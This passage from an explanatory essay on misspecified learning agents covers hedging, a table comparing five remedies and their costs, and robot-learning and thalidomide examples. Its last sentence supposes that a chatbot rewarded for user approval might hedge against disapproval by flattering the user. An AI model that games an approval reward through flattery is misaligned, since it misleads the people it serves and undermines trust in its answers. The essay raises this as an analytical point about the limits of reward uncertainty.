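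Hedging can also make the agent less useful, because the agent responds to the size of the misfit and not its direction. Suppose the user accepts 70% of suggestions, and 60% is still the closest rate on the assistant's list. The assistant should show every suggestion, and it would do so without hedging. The well-calibrated assistant shows only about 38% of them, so the user misses most of the useful ones.

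Hedging against a wrong model can reduce a known bias or make it worse. Lanzani shows that people who mistake their average tax rate for their marginal rate overwork less when they hedge, because working less reduces their exposure to a tax they don't fully understand. But a buyer who neglects the link between price and quality already bids too little, and hedging can make not buying even more attractive. If the buyer's model fits the data perfectly, hedging has no effect, because the buyer hedges only in response to misfit.

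### What the remedies cost

These results are relevant to five practical remedies. For each remedy, the table shows the burden on users and which of the three causes of harm remain: a wrong model, a wrong objective or too little exploration.

| Remedy | Main cost to users | Causes it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exploration | Some get options that the system expects to be worse | Wrong model, wrong objective |
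| Richer model class | Slower learning, with more errors in the meantime | Wrong objective, too little exploration |
| Slower updating | They have to repeat valid corrections | All three |
| Outside measures of benefit | Time, privacy and delay | Wrong model, too little exploration |
| Keeping uncertainty about the reward | More questions and less help | Wrong model, too little exploration |

Exploration doesn't correct a wrong model if the agent pools all its data, as the airline did. Exploration can also harm the people involved while benefiting others. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness, with terrible effects on unborn children. Evidence from that disaster later led to a successful treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer.

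A richer model class works best when the agent also explores, because it needs evidence about actions the agent rarely takes. The worker who overestimated how fast tax rates rise, for example, had data from only one level of effort. Bobu and colleagues suggest switching to a richer class only when confidence is low under every hypothesis, which would save data and computing power in ordinary use.

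Slower updating helps most when it is selective, as it is in the robot. If a learner gives every observation half its usual weight, the same hypothesis still fits best, so the learner reaches the same wrong conclusion, but more slowly. After six days of watching Alice, it would put the odds against her caring about the paper at about 40 to 1 instead of 1,600 to 1, and those odds would keep rising as she waited.

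Of the five, only outside measures directly address a wrong objective. Bobu and colleagues could measure how far the robot was from the right behaviour because they had told participants what to teach it. A robot in someone's home has no record of what the user wants to teach it, so it would have to ask the user. When the effects are delayed, as with advice to quit a job, many users might not reply to a follow-up.

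Keeping uncertainty about the reward helps if the true reward is among the system's hypotheses. Otherwise, as Bobu and colleagues point out, the system only weighs its hypotheses against one another and assigns no probability to all of them being wrong. Estimating β or hedging as Lanzani proposes partly allows for that possibility, but a hedge protects only the payoff that the system measures. A chatbot rewarded for approval would hedge against disapproval, and the safest way to do that might be to flatter the user.
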